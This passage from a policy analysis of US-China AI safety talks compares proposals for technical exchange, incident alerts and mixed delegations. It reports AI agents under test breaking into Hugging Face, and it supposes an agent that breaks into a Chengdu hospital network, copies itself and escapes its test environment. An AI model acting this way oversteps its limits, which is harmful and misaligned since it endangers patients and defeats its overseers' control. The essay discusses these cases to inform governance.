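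Unlike CAISSI, the Cyberspace Administration can stop a company from offering many AI services to the public, because companies need its approval first. China's problem, which differs somewhat from America's, is that Beijing has not given any single body both the job of assessing extreme risks and the authority to act on them.

Beijing chose Vice Premier He Lifeng to lead its side of the 2026 talks. He Lifeng oversees finance and trade, and his allies still have influence inside the state planning commission. Cai Qi, whom Beijing had reportedly considered sending, has more influence over the cyberspace regulator and the security agencies. Cai might have found it easier to order an investigation of an AI company, while He Lifeng was better placed to settle a dispute over tariffs. But He Lifeng already ran the trade talks, so his selection may be weak evidence of how Beijing ranks AI risks.

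CnAISDA, which Chinese researchers launched in February 2025, is the nearest Chinese equivalent to CAISI, but it is a network of existing institutes, not a government agency. It does not test models itself, although members such as Shanghai AI Lab do. Another member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, so inviting its researchers could cause a political dispute before talks about testing began.

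According to the Asia Society, CAISI's staff had not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers, even at international meetings both attended. The two groups may also want different things. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a model to assess it properly, but officials in Washington can easily see this as an attempt to obtain American technology. When American companies let the US government test their models in secret, Chinese officials may conclude that the companies have become part of the US security state.

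### Four proposals for the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander want government specialists to meet regularly and share what they know, without bargaining. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, in which each country adopts the safety measures it considers useful, whatever the other does. The specialists would discuss AI that helps people with hacking or weapons, and failures such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. They would compare ways to test models, make them do what users intend and keep them inside safe environments. Each delegation would include both senior officials and experts, to avoid another mismatch like the one in Geneva.

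Excluding export controls should make it easier to protect these meetings from the dispute over chips. It may already have helped in September, when the American side kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Bessent's later plan to exchange testing practices, as ChinaTechNews reported it, also resembles MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal, although trade negotiators lead the talks.

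The ban on bargaining is harder to defend because some safety measures only work if both governments make a promise. An incident channel, for example, is of little use if one side answers within ten minutes and the other takes days. MacCarthy and Schonander allow for a commitment to make contact in urgent cases, so their proposal may need slightly more negotiation than they suggest.

Singer would concentrate on the most extreme risks and how to test for them. He compares this to crash-testing cars, but notes that AI models change after release because developers update them and users discover new abilities. The two sides could discuss how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses, but should not reveal how they get models to disclose sensitive data or share specialised biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous. Singer also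 wants AI companies to advise the American side, since they know their own models best, while officials stay alert to the companies' commercial interests.

This agenda is narrow enough for a few specialists to handle, and less likely to fail than a broad one. The Center for American Progress wanted the September dialogue to consider how fast companies develop the most advanced models. That would have been much harder because both governments want to lead. But a narrow agenda depends on someone choosing the right risks in advance. Singer's proposal mostly concerns misuse, and a serious but not extreme accident might receive little attention.

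The Asia Society expects a layered structure to develop over one or two years. Expert bodies would compare tests, and security officials and diplomats would oversee them. The governments would add small agreements on risks that both recognise, beginning with hacking and biological misuse. The agreements would extend to loss of control only in the most optimistic version. This is the most direct attempt to close the gap between testers and negotiators, because it gives testing and political decisions to different people and connects them. It also needs the most coordination from governments that already coordinate poorly.

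Arms-control officials could lead instead, since they know how to define an obligation, check compliance and keep talking to an adversary. The Asia Society objects to this because of the commercial interests at stake. An advanced AI model belongs to a company that wants to sell it and hide its methods from competitors, while a missile usually belongs to the government that negotiates over it.

Earlier treaties show that commercial interests can make arms control difficult without making it impossible. Drug companies' fear of losing trade secrets helped turn the United States against the biological weapons protocol. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, lets international inspectors into commercial chemical plants, and the main American chemical industry association supported it. The objection is also much weaker for incident warnings. A company might fight a rule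 that delayed its next product by six months, but it has less to lose if a diplomat tells Beijing that one of its tests has gone wrong.

### An AI agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a hospital network in Chengdu. Doctors lose access to patients' records. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to servers in California, but they cannot tell whether criminals, American spies or an accident caused the break-in. A similar break-in happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

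None of the proposals sets out a full procedure for such a case, so the answers below are inferences from who would be involved and what they usually do.

| Proposal | Who receives the alert? | What do they ask first? | What can they order? | What might they miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical exchange | Government model testers | Which model is it, and is it still running? | Nothing | Whether the other government thinks it is under attack |
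| Narrow agenda on extreme risks | Probably testers, with help from the company | Why did earlier tests not predict this? | Nothing | An accident too small to count as extreme |
| Layered structure | A security or diplomatic office, which calls the testers | Was it deliberate, and can the company stop it? | Possibly emergency limits on the company | Time-sensitive details that get stuck between offices |
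| Arms-control lead | The two arms-control offices | Did a government intend this? | Nothing directly, but they can ask their leaders to act | Technical signs that other hospitals are at risk |

The testers would probably understand the accident fastest. They might ask whether the agent could copy itself, which passwords it had obtained and whether it was still active elsewhere. But a Chinese general who suspected an American attack would have little reason to accept an engineer's assurance that it wasn't one. Arms-control officials would be better at giving that assurance, and could explain what their government had done to investigate. But they would ask about intent first, and the hospital might lose time if the agent was still moving through its network.

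Singer's agenda would be more useful before and after the accident than during it. Shared test methods might reveal in advance that a model tends to leave its test environment, and the companies' involvement would help officials find the right engineers. But his limits on sharing could cause trouble, because Chinese investigators would want to know exactly how the agent had entered the hospital, and American officials might consider the answer too useful to hackers to share.

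A layered structure looks best for this case if the layers can work at the same time. A diplomat could tell Beijing that the United States was not attacking while a tester spoke to the hospital's defenders. If the tester had to wait for the diplomat's permission, it could be worse than a simple exchange between specialists.

It is less clear who could order the American company to act. The June order makes testing voluntary, and export controls restrict who may use a model, which is different from forcing a company to end a test. The company would probably shut the agent down without an order, to avoid harming patients or facing lawsuits. If it had lost control of the agent, an order would not help much, and officials could help most by showing Chinese network defenders how to recognise and block the agent.

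The company might also hesitate to report the accident. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. American hacking laws generally require intent, so a true accident might not be a crime, but the company's lawyers could still advise it to say little until they knew more. Combining reporting with punishment may therefore lead to fewer accidents being reported, as with laboratory leaks.

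The problem changes if a Chinese AI agent breaks into an American hospital's network. Chinese regulators could probably put more pressure on the company, but their registration system covers AI services, so a model still being tested might not have gone through it. American officials would also wonder whether calling it an accident was a cover for spying. They had similar doubts in 2015, when Chinese investigators reportedly described the theft of American personnel files as an ordinary crime.

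The new incident channel is supposed to help with cases like these. The idea dates back at least to the weeks after the Geneva talks, when Ruhl (2024) argued for one in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* finds four weaknesses in the existing presidential and military lines: speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. A new line would not fix the lack of expertise by itself. A Treasury official who answered the call about Chengdu with no tester on duty could only promise to call back.

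The Treasury has some preparation, because the June order also told it to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. This might give it useful contacts among network defenders. But the clearinghouse may be short of money, since the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for it in 2027. It is also unclear whether the clearinghouse's specialists would be available to answer the incident channel. According to EconoTimes, the channel's staffing had still not been announced in mid-November.

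Any of these arrangements would work better with practice. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency happens. American and Soviet naval officers had this habit, and they also commanded or advised the people who had to follow the rules. AI testers could develop it too, but they would still need someone with them who could speak for the government.

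### What mixed delegations cost

A delegation with testers, security officials, diplomats and trade negotiators would have fewer gaps in its knowledge, but each agency would want to approve what the others said. Suppose eight offices must approve the first alert about the Chengdu hospital, and each has a 90% chance of replying within an hour. If their delays are unrelated, the chance that all eight reply in time is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. With three offices, it is about 73%. Officials would probably hurry in a real emergency, but some would be asleep, travelling or wanting to consult a lawyer.

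Governments could avoid much of this delay by approving a standard first message in advance. It could give the time of the accident, the type of system involved and a contact who is available immediately, without admitting fault. The duty officer could send it before the agencies agree on a fuller account. Advance approval would not work as well for ordinary negotiations, where the agencies may disagree about what their government wants.

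Mixed delegations can also make it harder to know who is in charge. Suppose a Chinese official asks whether the United States considers a model dangerous. The NSA's director decides whether the model meets the hacking threshold, CAISSI may have tested it for something else, and Bessent leads the talks. Clayton's group is supposed to coordinate all of them. Three American officials could honestly give different answers, and their Chinese counterparts might reasonably treat the most convenient one as official policy. Naming one person who can make commitments would reduce the confusion, but the United States would again have to choose which agency that person should come from.

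Secrecy would limit what the testers could contribute even if they joined the delegation. The hacking test is classified because publishing it could reveal what the United States knows about cyber attack and defence. An NSA specialist in the delegation might therefore understand a Chinese test but be forbidden to compare it with the American one. CAISI would normally have more to share, but it has stopped publishing its reports. The Congressional Research Service adds that government systems holding sensitive details about models could attract hackers, so companies may want to tell officials less if those officials also meet Chinese delegations.

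Including trade negotiators also creates a risk that safety becomes a bargaining chip. An official with authority over tariffs could use it to obtain a useful safety commitment, such as a promise to answer alerts at any hour, but could later threaten to stop answering them unless the other side cut its tariffs. Separating AI safety from export controls, as MacCarthy and Schonander propose, would remove one temptation, but negotiators could still use safety to bargain over tariffs, rare earths and farm purchases. The two governments could agree to keep the incident channel open during trade disputes, although either president could still break that promise.
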